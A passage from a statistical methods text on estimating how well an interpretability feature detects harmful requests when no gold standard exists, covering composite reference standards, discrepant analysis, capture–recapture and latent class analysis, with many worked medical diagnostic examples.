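The "all" rule also doesn't require knowing the judge's specificity precisely. If the specificity were 98.8% instead of 99%, a Rogan–Gladen correction that assumed 99% would give a recall of 50%. The "all" rule would accept about ten more harmless snippets, and the apparent recall would hardly change. The rule also reduces the judge's workload, because the judge reads only the 11,950 snippets that the keyword rule accepts. But for very rare concepts, even the "all" rule accepts too many harmless texts. With the same detectors,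 the apparent recall would be 56% at a prevalence of 0.1% and 34% at 0.01%.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the errors being independent. If both components mostly accept blunt requests, which the feature also tends to catch, the "all" rule will overestimate recall.

The "all" rule is a poor way to estimate precision because it counts the harmful requests it rejects as harmless. The feature's precision is 80%, but the "all" rule would give 53%, while the "any" rule would give 79%. Researchers who want both recall and precision should use a different rule for each, or estimate precision by reading firing texts as before.

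### Adding more components

Adding detectors does not always improve the reference. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) show in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* that each component added under the "any" rule raises the rule's sensitivity but lowers its specificity, unless all the components have perfect specificity.

Suppose we add a classifier with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%, again with independent errors. Three components also allow a two-of-three rule, whose recall is

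q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃ − 2q₁q₂q₃

The same formula with e in place of q gives its false-positive rate.

| Reference | Its recall | Harmless snippets accepted | Feature's apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 95% | 9,900 | 29% |
| Keyword rule alone | 70% | 4,950 | 35% |
| Any of two | 98.5% | 14,800 | 24% |
| Both | 66.5% | 50 | 60% |
| Any of three | 99.9% | 24,550 | 17% |
| At least two of three | 95.3% | 200 | 59% |
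| All three | 59.9% | Fewer than 1 | 60% |

The two-of-three rule looks like the best compromise. It accepts few enough harmless snippets to give a nearly correct estimate, and it keeps 95% of the harmful requests instead of 60%. The estimate therefore depends less on whether the rejected requests resemble the accepted ones. Under the "all" rule, each added component reduces the share of harmful requests kept, and components after the first two can barely improve specificity.

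A single unspecific component can greatly reduce the specificity of an "any" rule. In *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, MacLean, Kohli and colleagues (2022) reanalysed results from tests for tuberculosis outside the lungs at a hospital in New Delhi. For tuberculosis in the lining around the lungs, they estimated a specificity of 99.4% for culture, 99.3% for microscopy and only 74.7% for a test that measures an enzyme. If the errors are independent, an "any" rule with culture and microscopy has a specificity of 98.7%, but adding the enzyme test reduces it to 73.7%.

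MacLean and colleagues put the sensitivity of Xpert, a DNA test, at 38%. By the apparent-recall formula, Xpert would score about 37% against the first composite and 26% against the second, even though about a third of the patients had the disease. For a concept found in 1% of texts, a component as unspecific as the enzyme test would make an "any" rule useless. MacLean and colleagues also compared composites that required one, two, three or four positive results. Xpert's measured accuracy varied widely between them, and none of the composites was fully accurate.

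### When the feature is part of the rule

If the feature is one of the combined detectors, its own output affects which texts count as containing the concept. The resulting error is called incorporation bias. An "all" rule that includes the feature automatically gives it a recall of 100%, because a text can count as containing the concept only if the feature fires on it.

Less extreme rules also overestimate recall. Suppose the reference includes every snippet accepted by at least two of the feature, the judge and the keyword rule. A harmful request that the feature catches is included if either of the other two accepts it, but one that the feature misses is included only if both do. The reference contains 8,642 snippets, and the feature fires on 5,932 of them, so the feature's apparent recall is 69% instead of 60%.

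*Accuracy of Xpert Ultra in Diagnosis of Pulmonary Tuberculosis among Children*, a study from Uganda, measured the Ultra test's sensitivity against two references. Against culture, Ultra detected 18 of 31 cases, or 58%. It was also positive for 18 children whose cultures were negative. Against a composite of several tests, it detected 36 of 50 cases, or 72%. Ultra had only 36 positive results in total, so the composite must have counted all of them as cases, including the 18 that culture had not confirmed.

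The older Xpert test detected 14 of 31 cases against culture (45%) but only 16 of 50 against the composite (32%). Ultra's lead over it grew from 13 percentage points to 40. Some of Ultra's extra positives may well have been real infections that culture missed, but the composite counts them all as infections, so it can't show how many were real.

In *Of gastro and the gold standard*, Fisman, Greer and colleagues (2009) evaluated three tests for norovirus on 189 specimens. Their composite counted a specimen as positive if electron microscopy detected the virus or if both an immunoassay and a genetic test did. The immunoassay's sensitivity was 97% against this composite, but 86% in a statistical model that estimated the error rates of all three tests together. When the immunoassay missed an infection, the composite could detect it only through electron microscopy, which by the model's estimate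 finds just 18% of infections. The composite was therefore a poor way to find the immunoassay's misses, though the 86% is also uncertain because the model assumes that the tests' errors are independent.

Incorporation can also distort a comparison by favouring the older test. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of a blood marker for infection in newborns. In ten of them, the reference standard included a test that the researchers were comparing with the new marker. Comparing a new "harmful request" feature with an existing keyword filter would likewise favour the filter if the composite included it.

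The remedy is to leave every detector under evaluation out of the composite. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a composite reference standard. *Diagnostic accuracy of low-complexity, manual nucleic acid amplification tests*, a review of tuberculosis tests, likewise allows a composite to include genetic tests only if they are "other than the index test".

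### Rechecking only the disagreements

When the judge and the feature disagree on thousands of snippets, a researcher may want another detector to settle just those cases. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. They compare the new test with an imperfect reference, accept the result where the two agree, and use another test, the resolver, where they don't.

This amounts to a two-of-three rule that includes the feature. The resolver decides only where the feature and the judge disagree, because when they agree they already form a majority. With the keyword rule as the resolver, the running example again gives a recall of 69%. The judge correctly identifies 3,800 of the feature's misses, but the keyword rule fails to confirm 1,140 of them. The feature and the judge both accept another 5,700 harmful requests, which count without further checks.

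*A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* used this method to assess a new test for eight sexually transmitted infections. The study rechecked 52 disagreements with a third test, which supported the new test in 34 cases and the earlier result in 18. The new test had at first missed 16 samples, about a third of those that earlier tests had found positive for chlamydia. The third test found ten of these positive and six negative, and the final sensitivity was 77%. Some of the earlier results may have been wrong, but nobody rechecked the samples on which the tests agreed, so any errors they shared remained hidden.

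*Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis* describes a similar procedure in Chinese hospitals. The researchers used DNA sequencing to settle 11 disagreements between two chlamydia tests on urine samples, and reported 100% sensitivity for the test under evaluation. An infection that both tests missed could not have lowered this figure.

Alula Hadgu, William Miller and other statisticians and epidemiologists have criticised discrepant analysis since the 1990s, and the US Food and Drug Administration considers it an inappropriate way to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Subtil and colleagues agree that it usually overestimates accuracy, but found that it can still come closer to the truth than other simple methods. In their main example, the new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, each of the two reference tests has a sensitivity of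 60% and a specificity of 95%, and the prevalence is 10%. With independent errors, their formulas give these sensitivities:

| Method | Estimated sensitivity (true value 90%) |
|---|---|
| One reference test | 56% |
| Any of two | 49% |
| Both | 85% |
| Discrepant analysis | 94% |

Discrepant analysis has the smallest error here, but its estimate is too high. Subtil and colleagues consider an overestimate more serious than an underestimate in medicine, and it is also more serious for a company that relies on a feature to catch harmful requests. In the running example, where the concept is rarer and the detectors are more specific, the "all" rule also has the smaller error.

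A better resolver helps only with the cases where the feature and the judge disagree. If people who make no mistakes settle all of these cases, the estimate is 61%, which is close to the truth because only 200 harmful requests are missed by both the feature and the judge. With the strict judge from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of blunt requests but 30% of indirect ones, about 2,620 would be missed by both. The estimate would then be 81%, even if people still settled every disagreement correctly.

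Umemneku Chikere and colleagues mention modified versions that also recheck some of the agreements, and call for more research on whether these remove the bias. If the rechecked cases are a random sample and the resolver is accurate, this is stratified sampling, with the usual difficulty that the group both detectors reject is very large (about 979,000 snippets in the example with the more lenient judge).

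### Choosing the components

Naaktgeboren and colleagues note that combining several tests helps only if some tests can correct the errors of others. If microscopy detects the same infections as culture, adding it to an "any" rule that already includes culture doesn't raise the rule's sensitivity. They suggest choosing tests that measure different biological aspects of a disease, and hiding each test's result from the people who interpret the others. Likewise, a judge's prompt should leave out the keyword matches.

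When researchers use a composite to evaluate a feature, the components' errors should also have different causes from the feature's errors. A language model judge and a keyword rule are a reasonable pair, because the judge may misclassify a novelist's question about poisons, while the keyword rule misses requests that use unexpected words. However, researchers shouldn't build the keyword list from texts on which the feature fires. The list would then contain wording that the feature already detects, and the composite would leave out many of the feature's misses, much as if the feature were part of the composite.

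A supervised classifier that uses another language model's activations can be a good third component, because it doesn't depend on what the first model represents. People have to label its training texts, and neither the feature nor the judge can be used to select those texts. If the judge supplied the labels, the classifier would learn to repeat the judge's false positives, and requiring both the classifier and the judge to accept a text would remove few of them.

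A second autoencoder trained on the same activations is a poor choice for a second detector. If the model doesn't represent an indirect request as harmful, neither autoencoder can recover that information. The same training pressure also makes feature absorption likely in both. MacLean and colleagues describe the same problem in tuberculosis testing, where culture, microscopy and Xpert work differently but all need enough bacteria in the sample, so a patient with few bacteria may test negative on all three.

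Similar components can also share false positives. In *Accuracy of parasitological and immunological tests for the screening of human schistosomiasis*, Beltrame, Guerriero and colleagues (2017) counted people as infected with this parasitic disease if microscopy found eggs or at least two of four other tests were positive. The team was also evaluating those four tests, three of which detect antibodies. One antibody test, ELISA, had a specificity of 84% against microscopy alone and 99.6% against the composite.

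Some of this increase is probably real, because microscopy misses many infections and so makes correct positive results look false. But antibody tests can also react to other pathogens. If two tests react to the same other pathogen, the composite counts the patient as infected and both false positives as correct. Beltrame and colleagues acknowledge that they can't assume the tests' errors are independent, and that one can object to including the tests under evaluation in the composite. A statistical model gave ELISA nearly the same specificity, 99.4%, but this is weak confirmation because the model used the same tests and assumed that their errors were independent.

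### The case for a fixed rule

Naaktgeboren and colleagues regard reproducibility as the main advantage of composites, because the same test results always lead to the same diagnosis and anyone can see how it was reached. They accept that choosing the rule is subjective, but they recommend a composite that reflects the current working definition when nobody can define the true disease status. This argument is fairly strong for features, since many of their concepts have no agreed definition either. If the word list is published and the judge's version and prompt are fixed, another team can run both on the same corpus and check the reported recall.

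*Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, published in 2018, argues that this transparency doesn't justify using a composite. The paper points out that researchers can estimate a test's accuracy without the yes or no that doctors need to decide on treatment, and that a composite ignores the uncertainty in its own verdicts. Using the same rule also doesn't make results comparable across studies, because the results change with prevalence. Applying the "any" rule to the judge and the keyword rule, for example, gives the feature an estimated recall of 24% when the concept is in 1% of texts and 53% when it is in 10%.

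A composite is more useful for comparing features on one corpus than for estimating their absolute recall. Even the "any" rule ranks features correctly if their errors are independent of the composite's and they rarely fire on harmless text, because it then lowers their estimated recalls by about the same factor. Estimating absolute recall requires a rule that rarely flags harmless text and evidence that the component detectors don't tend to miss the same texts as the feature.

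Naaktgeboren and colleagues also recommend reporting the new test's results separately for each combination of component results. For a feature, this means publishing how many snippets fall into each of the four groups in the first table above and how often the feature fires in each. Readers can then apply a different rule and see how much the result depends on the 17,950 snippets about which the judge and the keyword rule disagree. Of these snippets, 3,200 are harmful, but the "any" rule counts all of them as harmful and the "all" rule counts none.

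## Estimating misses from the overlap of two detectors

Sometimes nobody can read the texts on which the feature is silent. For example, a company may delete every conversation that none of its detectors flagged, or give an outside auditor only the flagged ones. The Begg and Greenes correction then fails, because it requires checking some of the silent texts.

Medical researchers call this extreme verification bias. Broemeling applies the term to studies in which only patients who test positive get the gold-standard test. In a study of two tests, patients usually get the gold-standard test if either of the two is positive. *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* calls this a paired screen-positive design.

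In the running example, the feature and the keyword rule together flag about 15,200 snippets. Suppose people read all of these without making mistakes and find 8,800 harmful requests.

| Harmful requests | Keyword rule accepts | Keyword rule rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 4,200 | 1,800 | 6,000 |
| Feature silent | 2,800 | ? | ? |
| Total | 7,000 | ? | ? |

### What the counts show without further assumptions

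Each detector's recall is the number of harmful requests it finds divided by the same unknown total. The total cancels when we divide one recall by the other, so the feature's recall is 0.86 times the keyword rule's (6,000 ÷ 7,000). In Broemeling's invented example, 21 of 82 patients are negative on both a CT and an MRI scan and never have a biopsy. CT finds 26 cancers and MRI finds 23, so CT's sensitivity is 1.13 times MRI's, however many of those 21 patients have cancer.

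The biostatistician Pepe compares this situation to a case-control study, which can show how much more common a disease is among smokers than among other people, but not how common it is in either group. A researcher can test whether the difference between two recalls could be due to chance using only the requests that one detector found and the other missed, here 1,800 for one detector and 2,800 for the other.

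We can also use the same data to compare the gain in recall with the added false positives. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* divides the extra false positives of the more sensitive test by its extra true positives. The keyword rule finds 1,000 more harmful requests than the feature but also accepts 3,450 more harmless snippets, or about 3.5 for each extra request. This ratio depends on prevalence, so it doesn't apply to a corpus where harmful requests are more or less common.

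The counts also set an upper limit on each detector's recall. The corpus contains at least 8,800 harmful requests, so the feature's recall is at most 6,000 ÷ 8,800, or 68%, and the keyword rule's is at most 80%. The lower limit is still 0.6%, which is too low to be useful. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) describes a method that reports the range of values consistent with the data. In one study of a heart scan, doctors had verified the diagnosis for only 78 of 487 patients. Alonzo's counts are consistent with any sensitivity from about 10% to 83%.

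*Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* used the upper limit as its estimate. The study gave women three tests and verified only those with at least one positive result. It reported absolute sensitivities on the grounds that women with three negative results had almost no chance of disease. This may do little harm if the three tests together miss a very small share of cases, but a low rate of cases among the unflagged doesn't ensure that. In the running example, only 0.12% of the unflagged snippets contain a harmful request, but these 1,200 requests are 12% of all harmful requests.

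### Adding independence

To go from a limit to an estimate, we assume that the feature and the keyword rule find harmful requests independently. The feature then catches the same share of the requests that the keyword rule finds as of all harmful requests. Let n₁ be the number that the feature finds, n₂ the number that the keyword rule finds, m the number that both find and N the unknown total. Then

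m ÷ n₂ = n₁ ÷ N

The left-hand side is the feature's estimated recall, 4,200 ÷ 7,000 = 60%. Solving for N gives

N = n₁n₂ ÷ m = 6,000 × 7,000 ÷ 4,200 = 10,000

The estimated number that both detectors miss is the number only the feature finds, times the number only the keyword rule finds, divided by m, the number both find. That is 1,800 × 2,800 ÷ 4,200, or 1,200.

This is the earlier apparent-recall formula with the keyword rule as the judge, after people have removed its false positives.

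To estimate the feature's recall, people only have to check snippets that the keyword rule accepts. Among 200 of these drawn at random, about 117 would contain a harmful request, which gives the recall estimate a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Reaching the same margin with random silent snippets would require reading about 7,000 of them. The margin covers sampling error but not the error that arises if the detectors aren't independent.

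The estimate is called capture–recapture, a name that comes from animal ecology (*Capture-recapture methods in epidemiology*). Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and release them. If a tenth of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. Laplace had already used the same arithmetic to estimate the population of France, treating the roughly one million babies born in a year as the marked individuals. According to *Introduction to the handbook* (Manly, McDonald and Amstrup, 2005), newborns made up 71,866 of the 2,037,615 people in a sample of communities, which implied a national population of about 28.3 million.

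In *The Estimation of False Negatives in Medical Screening*, Goldberg and Wittes (1978) applied the method to screening programmes that don't follow up people with negative results, and illustrated it with data on breast cancer. In *A Capture-Recapture Approach for Estimation of Detection Probabilities in Aerial Surveys*, Maxim, Harrington and Kennedy (1981) applied it to objects in aerial surveys for which no ground truth exists.

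Capture–recapture can work well. *Where Have All the Interactions Gone?* estimated the share of real protein interactions that a common laboratory screen detects. For yeast, capture–recapture gave 16%, and a comparison with interactions already in the scientific literature gave 15% to 20%. For flies, capture–recapture gave 10%, and the comparison gave 6% to 26%.

### The conditions

*A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses*, a study of children in France, lists four conditions for this kind of estimate. Researchers must correctly identify the cases that the sources share, the population must not change between sources, the sources must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in a given source. If two detectors run on the same corpus, the population does not change between them.

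The overlap estimate also requires every find to be real. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when some are not in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. They studied the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 175,000 files for the proof checker Lean, and asked how often one file uses a definition or lemma from another. The team treated the record of these uses in the compiled files as complete. A text search finds only some of the uses and confuses items with similar names.

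The team used the compiled record as one list and the text search as the other. A simple search with 82% precision gave an estimated total 1.22 times the true one, and a better search with 87% precision gave an estimate 1.14 times the true total. When one list is complete, the ratio of the estimate to the true total always equals one divided by the other list's precision, so the searches' low recalls, 16% and 45%, did not affect it. The usual 95% interval for the simple search was 90,654 to 91,930 uses, but the sample contained 74,660.

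In the running example, both lists contain false positives until people check them. The unchecked counts would give a total of about 21,300 harmful requests instead of 10,000, and a recall of 35% for the feature.

Matching is easy when both detectors run on the same numbered snippets, but harder when, for example, one detector flags whole conversations and the other flags single messages. According to *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024), failing to match two records of the same case makes a list look less complete than it is, and matching records of different cases makes it look more complete.

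Dasylva and colleagues require an equal chance of detection for only one of the two lists. This helps here because the feature fires on 95% of blunt harmful requests but only 7.5% of indirect ones. If the keyword rule accepts 70% of each kind, the overlap is still 4,200 and the estimate is still 60%. The estimated recall is too high if the keyword rule also does better on blunt requests, and too low if it does better on indirect ones.

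One remedy is to make separate estimates for different kinds of text. Takamatsu and colleagues recommend this for their text searches, because the simple search found 97% of uses within a file but only 16% of uses across files. This remedy works only if researchers can tell which differences matter and sort the texts by them.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, found that screening data often contradict it. They proposed estimators that allow the tests to be associated, provided the association is the same in people with and without the disease. These estimators did better than the older ones in several studies that had checked everyone for the disease.

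For a rare concept, researchers can measure the association between the two detectors on harmless texts fairly well, because nearly all unflagged texts are harmless. But they have little reason to expect the same association on harmful texts. A feature and a keyword rule may both flag crime fiction because of its vocabulary, and may both miss indirect requests for an unrelated reason.

### What a third detector adds

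A third detector can reveal that two others are not independent. Suppose the feature and the keyword rule have the same recalls as before but share 4,800 finds instead of 4,200. The two-detector estimate of the total is then 8,750, and the estimate of the feature's recall is 69%. If the classifier with 90% recall is independent of both, pairing it with either one gives a total of 10,000 instead. The French HIV study compared pairs of sources in this way as a first check for dependence.

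Log-linear models use all three detectors at once. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 for each detector that finds a text and 0 for each that misses it. The model describes the expected number of concept-containing texts with each combination of results:

log(expected number) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + β₁₃x₁x₃ + β₂₃x₂x₃

The terms with two x's allow for dependence between pairs of detectors. For texts that all three detectors miss, every x is zero, so the expected number is e to the power β₀. With all the pair terms included, the estimate is

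n₀₀₀ = n₁₁₁ n₁₀₀ n₀₁₀ n₀₀₁ ÷ (n₁₁₀ n₁₀₁ n₀₁₁)

where n₁₁₀, for example, is the number that the first two detectors find and the third misses. In the example with 4,800 shared finds, this gives 180 harmful requests that all three miss, which brings the total to the correct 10,000.

The model assumes that the dependence between any two detectors is the same in texts the third finds and texts it misses. The data can't test this, because the model uses seven coefficients to fit the seven observed counts. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 harmful requests are in a language that none of the detectors can handle, and the detectors are independent on the other 9,000. The counts would be the same if the corpus had only those 9,000 harmful requests, so the feature's estimated recall would be 67%, and adding more such detectors wouldn't change it. Takamatsu and colleagues face the same limit, because some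 uses in the Lean proof arise only during compilation and have no name in the source text that a search could find.

Choosing the wrong pair terms can also give incorrect and even implausible totals, as Wesson (2022) warns in *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection*. *Recapture or Precapture?* examines sources that refer cases to each other, as when a clinic sends patients to a hospital that keeps its own list. For some referral patterns, the data can't determine any log-linear model that fits, and the standard models can then be very misleading. Text detectors depend on each other in a similar way if researchers train a classifier on the examples the feature found, or show a judge only the snippets that a keyword rule accepted.

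### Recent uses on text and model output

The closest use to the running example concerns prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, wanted to know how many markets about Africa or Latin America a keyword rule had missed. In a random sample of 2,000 markets, the keyword rule flagged 49 and a semantic classifier flagged 56, with 30 in common. Adegbenro used Chapman's version of the estimate, which reduces bias when counts are small:

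N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

The overlap between the two detectors gives an estimate of 90.9 relevant markets, with a 95% interval of 77.7 to 104.2, which implies a recall of 54% for the keyword rule. But the detectors tend to find the same markets, so the true total is probably higher and the recall lower. Adegbenro therefore treats the result as a diagnostic. The 26 markets that only the classifier found were more informative. Of these, 24 concerned sports or fell outside the study's scope, and one of the other two belonged to a known group of errors involving Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

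*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) estimates how many actions of AI agents are missing from all their logs. The main experiment replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system while two logging components failed together and restarted. A separate ledger of every action provided the ground truth. The estimate used two lists of actions. One merged two activity logs, and the other came from the final state of the environment, such as changed files. This is equivalent to a log-linear model that allows dependence only between the two logs.

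The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low, out of roughly 330. Both logs had lost the same actions during the breakdown, so their overlap was little help in estimating how many were missing. Two latents from one autoencoder would probably give similarly poor estimates.

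Even a record of a different kind doesn't guarantee a good estimate. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose actions that the final state couldn't show. Only 19% of the intervals then contained the truth, and they were barely wider than before. When the logs lost actions in blocks of 12, 56% of the intervals contained the truth, and widening them to allow for such blocks raised this to 95%. Snippets from the same conversation are also likely to be missed together, so an interval for a feature's recall should be calculated with the conversation as the unit.

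Theodoro gives six conditions for relying on the count. They include exact matching of records, at least two logs that list every kind of action individually, and one record that fails for different reasons from the others. Checking them requires examining how the system works, because the estimate doesn't show when they don't hold.

Theodoro also cites an attempt to count labelling errors from the overlap between language model judges. It produced valid intervals, but they were too wide to improve on a simple count. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) applies related estimators to the brands and websites that a model names when asked the same questions many times. The paper examines how data processing choices change the apparent completeness, and it does not claim to list everything the model could name.

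Anyone with access to the unflagged texts can test the estimate by reading some of them. In the running example, the estimate predicts about six harmful requests in every 5,000 unflagged snippets, so finding 20 would be strong evidence against independence. In Adegbenro's sample, it predicts about 16 relevant markets among the 1,925 that neither detector flagged, and one person could read all 1,925.

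## Inferring error rates from agreement with latent class analysis

The overlap estimate still required people to remove each detector's false positives, but latent class analysis can work without any human labels. It treats the presence of the concept as an unobserved variable that divides the texts into two "latent classes", and it infers each detector's error rates from how often the detectors agree and disagree. The models that Fisman and colleagues fitted to three norovirus tests and MacLean and colleagues fitted to tuberculosis tests are examples of latent class analysis.

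### The two-class model

Let θ be the prevalence of the concept, and let detector k have recall qₖ and false-positive rate eₖ. Write xₖ = 1 if detector k flags a text and xₖ = 0 if it doesn't. If the detectors' errors are conditionally independent, the probability of a given pattern of results x is

P(x) = θ Πₖ qₖ^xₖ (1 − qₖ)^(1−xₖ) + (1 − θ) Πₖ eₖ^xₖ (1 − eₖ)^(1−xₖ)

The first term covers texts that contain the concept and the second covers the rest. In the running example, the probability that the feature, the judge and the keyword rule all flag a snippet is 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.70 for harmful requests, plus a negligible amount for harmless snippets. The total is 0.399%, or 3,990 snippets in a million.

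The likelihood of the whole corpus is the product of P(x) over all texts. If nₓ texts have pattern x, its logarithm is

log L = Σ nₓ log P(x)

Fitting the model means finding the prevalence and error rates that maximize this quantity. The third column below shows what a researcher can count, and the fourth shows what the fitted model implies about each pattern.

| Feature | Judge and keyword rule | Snippets | Inferred harmful requests |
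|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Both accept | 3,990 | 3,990 |
| Fires | Only the judge accepts | 1,725 | 1,710 |
| Fires | Only the keyword rule accepts | 217 | 210 |
| Fires | Both reject | 1,568 | 90 |
| Silent | Both accept | 2,709 | 2,660 |
| Silent | Only the judge accepts | 10,976 | 1,140 |
| Silent | Only the keyword rule accepts | 5,033 | 140 |
| Silent | Both reject | 973,782 | 60 |

The last four rows add up to the feature's 4,000 misses. A composite reference standard has to count each pattern as entirely harmful or entirely harmless, whereas the latent class model gives each pattern a probability of being harmful. For example, when the feature does not fire and only the judge accepts a snippet, that probability is about a tenth.

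### Counting equations and unknowns

K detectors can produce 2ᴷ patterns of yes/no outputs. The shares of these patterns add up to one, so they give 2ᴷ − 1 independent equations. There are 2K + 1 unknowns: two error rates per detector and the prevalence. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, use this count to show which study designs can estimate the unknowns. A second corpus adds another 2ᴷ − 1 equations, but if the error rates are the same in both corpora, the only new unknown is the second corpus's prevalence.

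| Detectors | Corpora | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Two detectors in one corpus are therefore not enough to determine the error rates. The feature and the judge both flag 5,715 snippets, only the feature flags 1,785, and only the judge flags 13,685. At least three very different explanations fit these counts exactly.

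| Explanation | Prevalence | Feature's recall | Judge's recall | Judge's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge makes no errors | 1.94% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| The true rates | 1% | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| The feature makes no errors | 0.75% | 100% | 76% | 98.6% |

More snippets would not help choose between them. A researcher needs two more facts, such as the judge's recall and specificity from a calibration set. That leaves three unknowns, and the solution is the Rogan–Gladen correction.

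Some studies fit the model to only two detectors anyway. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two language model classifiers with a latent class model, but set its starting values from 400 human labels and used priors that assume the classifiers are usually right. Masaebi, Azizmohammad Looha and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Neutrophil Gelatinase-Associated Lipocalin and Cystatin C*, applied two blood tests for kidney disease to 72 patients and reported sensitivities of 91% and 89%, each with an interval of about ±4 percentage points. Even with a gold standard, a study would need about 200 patients with the disease to measure a sensitivity of 91% that precisely, so the precision must have come from the prior distributions, which the paper does not report.

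### Solving for three detectors

With three detectors, there are as many equations as unknowns. Pepe and Janes (2005) solved these equations by hand in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, so that researchers could see how the estimates depend on the raw counts.

The solution is easier to follow with Youden's index, J = q − e. Let pₐ be the share of texts that detector a flags and pₐᵦ the share that detectors a and b both flag. Their covariance measures how much more often they agree than they would by chance:

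cₐᵦ = pₐᵦ − pₐpᵦ

Substituting the model's expressions for these shares gives

cₐᵦ = θ(1 − θ)JₐJᵦ

Under conditional independence, two detectors agree more often than chance would predict only because both respond to the concept. Their covariance is therefore large when both are accurate and zero when either one flags the same share of texts with and without the concept.

The three covariances are not enough to separate the prevalence from the three J values. That takes the third central moment, which involves all three detectors:

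T = p₁₂₃ − p₁c₂₃ − p₂c₁₃ − p₃c₁₂ − p₁p₂p₃

Under the model, this equals

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃

Dividing T by the square root of the product of the covariances cancels all the J values:

V = T ÷ √(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ) ÷ √[θ(1 − θ)]

V depends only on the prevalence, and solving for it gives

θ = ½ [1 − V ÷ √(V² + 4)]

The index of detector 1 then follows from T and the covariance of the other two:

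J₁ = T ÷ [(1 − 2θ)c₂₃]

Finally, its recall and false-positive rate are

q₁ = p₁ + (1 − θ)J₁

e₁ = p₁ − θJ₁

In the running example, the feature flags 0.75% of snippets, the judge 1.94% and the keyword rule 1.195%. The covariances are 0.0055695 for the feature and the judge, 0.0041179 for the feature and the keyword rule, and 0.0064677 for the judge and the keyword rule. The third moment is 0.0037934. These values give V = 9.849 and a prevalence of 1%. The feature's index is 0.0037934 ÷ (0.98 × 0.0064677) = 0.5985, so its recall is 0.0075 + 0.99 × 0.5985 = 60%.

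A researcher can thus recover the true recall from the counts alone, without knowing the judge's specificity, which the Rogan–Gladen correction requires to within a fraction of a percentage point. But the researcher has to assume that the three detectors make errors independently of one another. Pepe and Janes point out that data from three detectors cannot be used to test this assumption, because estimating the model's parameters takes every equation the data provide.

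Pepe and Janes write the same solution slightly differently, and their working paper contains misprints, including a plus sign in the prevalence formula that should be a minus according to their derivation. The formulas above reproduce their estimates for three hearing tests on 666 people.

### When the concept is rare

For a rare concept, most of these terms are tiny. If the detectors also have few false positives, the covariance of the judge and the keyword rule is close to the share of texts that both accept, and the third moment is close to the share that all three flag. The formula for the feature's recall then reduces to

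recall ≈ texts that all three flag ÷ texts that the other two both flag

This is the same calculation as scoring the feature against the "all" composite of the judge and the keyword rule, which gave about 60% in the running example. It is also a form of capture–recapture. The second list contains the snippets that both other detectors accept, and their agreement replaces the human readers who removed false positives.

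The approximation also works on real data. Three radiologists checked chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining. Walter and Irwig analysed their readings and estimated a prevalence of 5.4%.

| Radiologist | X-rays that the other two both marked positive | Of these, marked positive by this radiologist | Simple ratio | Latent class estimate of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
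| 1 | 45 | 34 | 75.6% | 76.5% |
| 2 | 53 | 34 | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| 3 | 46 | 34 | 73.9% | 74.9% |

So for a rare concept, the full model often adds little to a well-chosen composite. It adds more when chance agreement between the other detectors is no longer negligible. At a prevalence of 0.01%, where the "all" composite put the feature's recall at 34%, the latent class formulas subtract the chance agreement and still give 60%. But the subtraction is correct only if the judge and the keyword rule accept harmless snippets independently, and the model relies more heavily on this assumption as its advantage over the composite grows.

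### Fitting the model step by step

There is no simple formula for more than three detectors, and even with three, a small sample can produce estimates below zero or above 100%. Researchers therefore usually fit the model by computer. The classic method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which addresses how to measure errors in patient records when nobody knows the right answers. The paper describes the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm as a "slow but sure" way to do this.

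The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the first, it uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that each text contains the concept:

w(x) = θ Πₖ qₖ^xₖ (1 − qₖ)^(1−xₖ) ÷ P(x)

In the second, it treats these probabilities as fractional labels and recalculates the rates by simple counting, with each sum running over all texts:

θ = Σ w ÷ N

qₖ = Σ w xₖ ÷ Σ w

eₖ = Σ (1 − w) xₖ ÷ Σ (1 − w)

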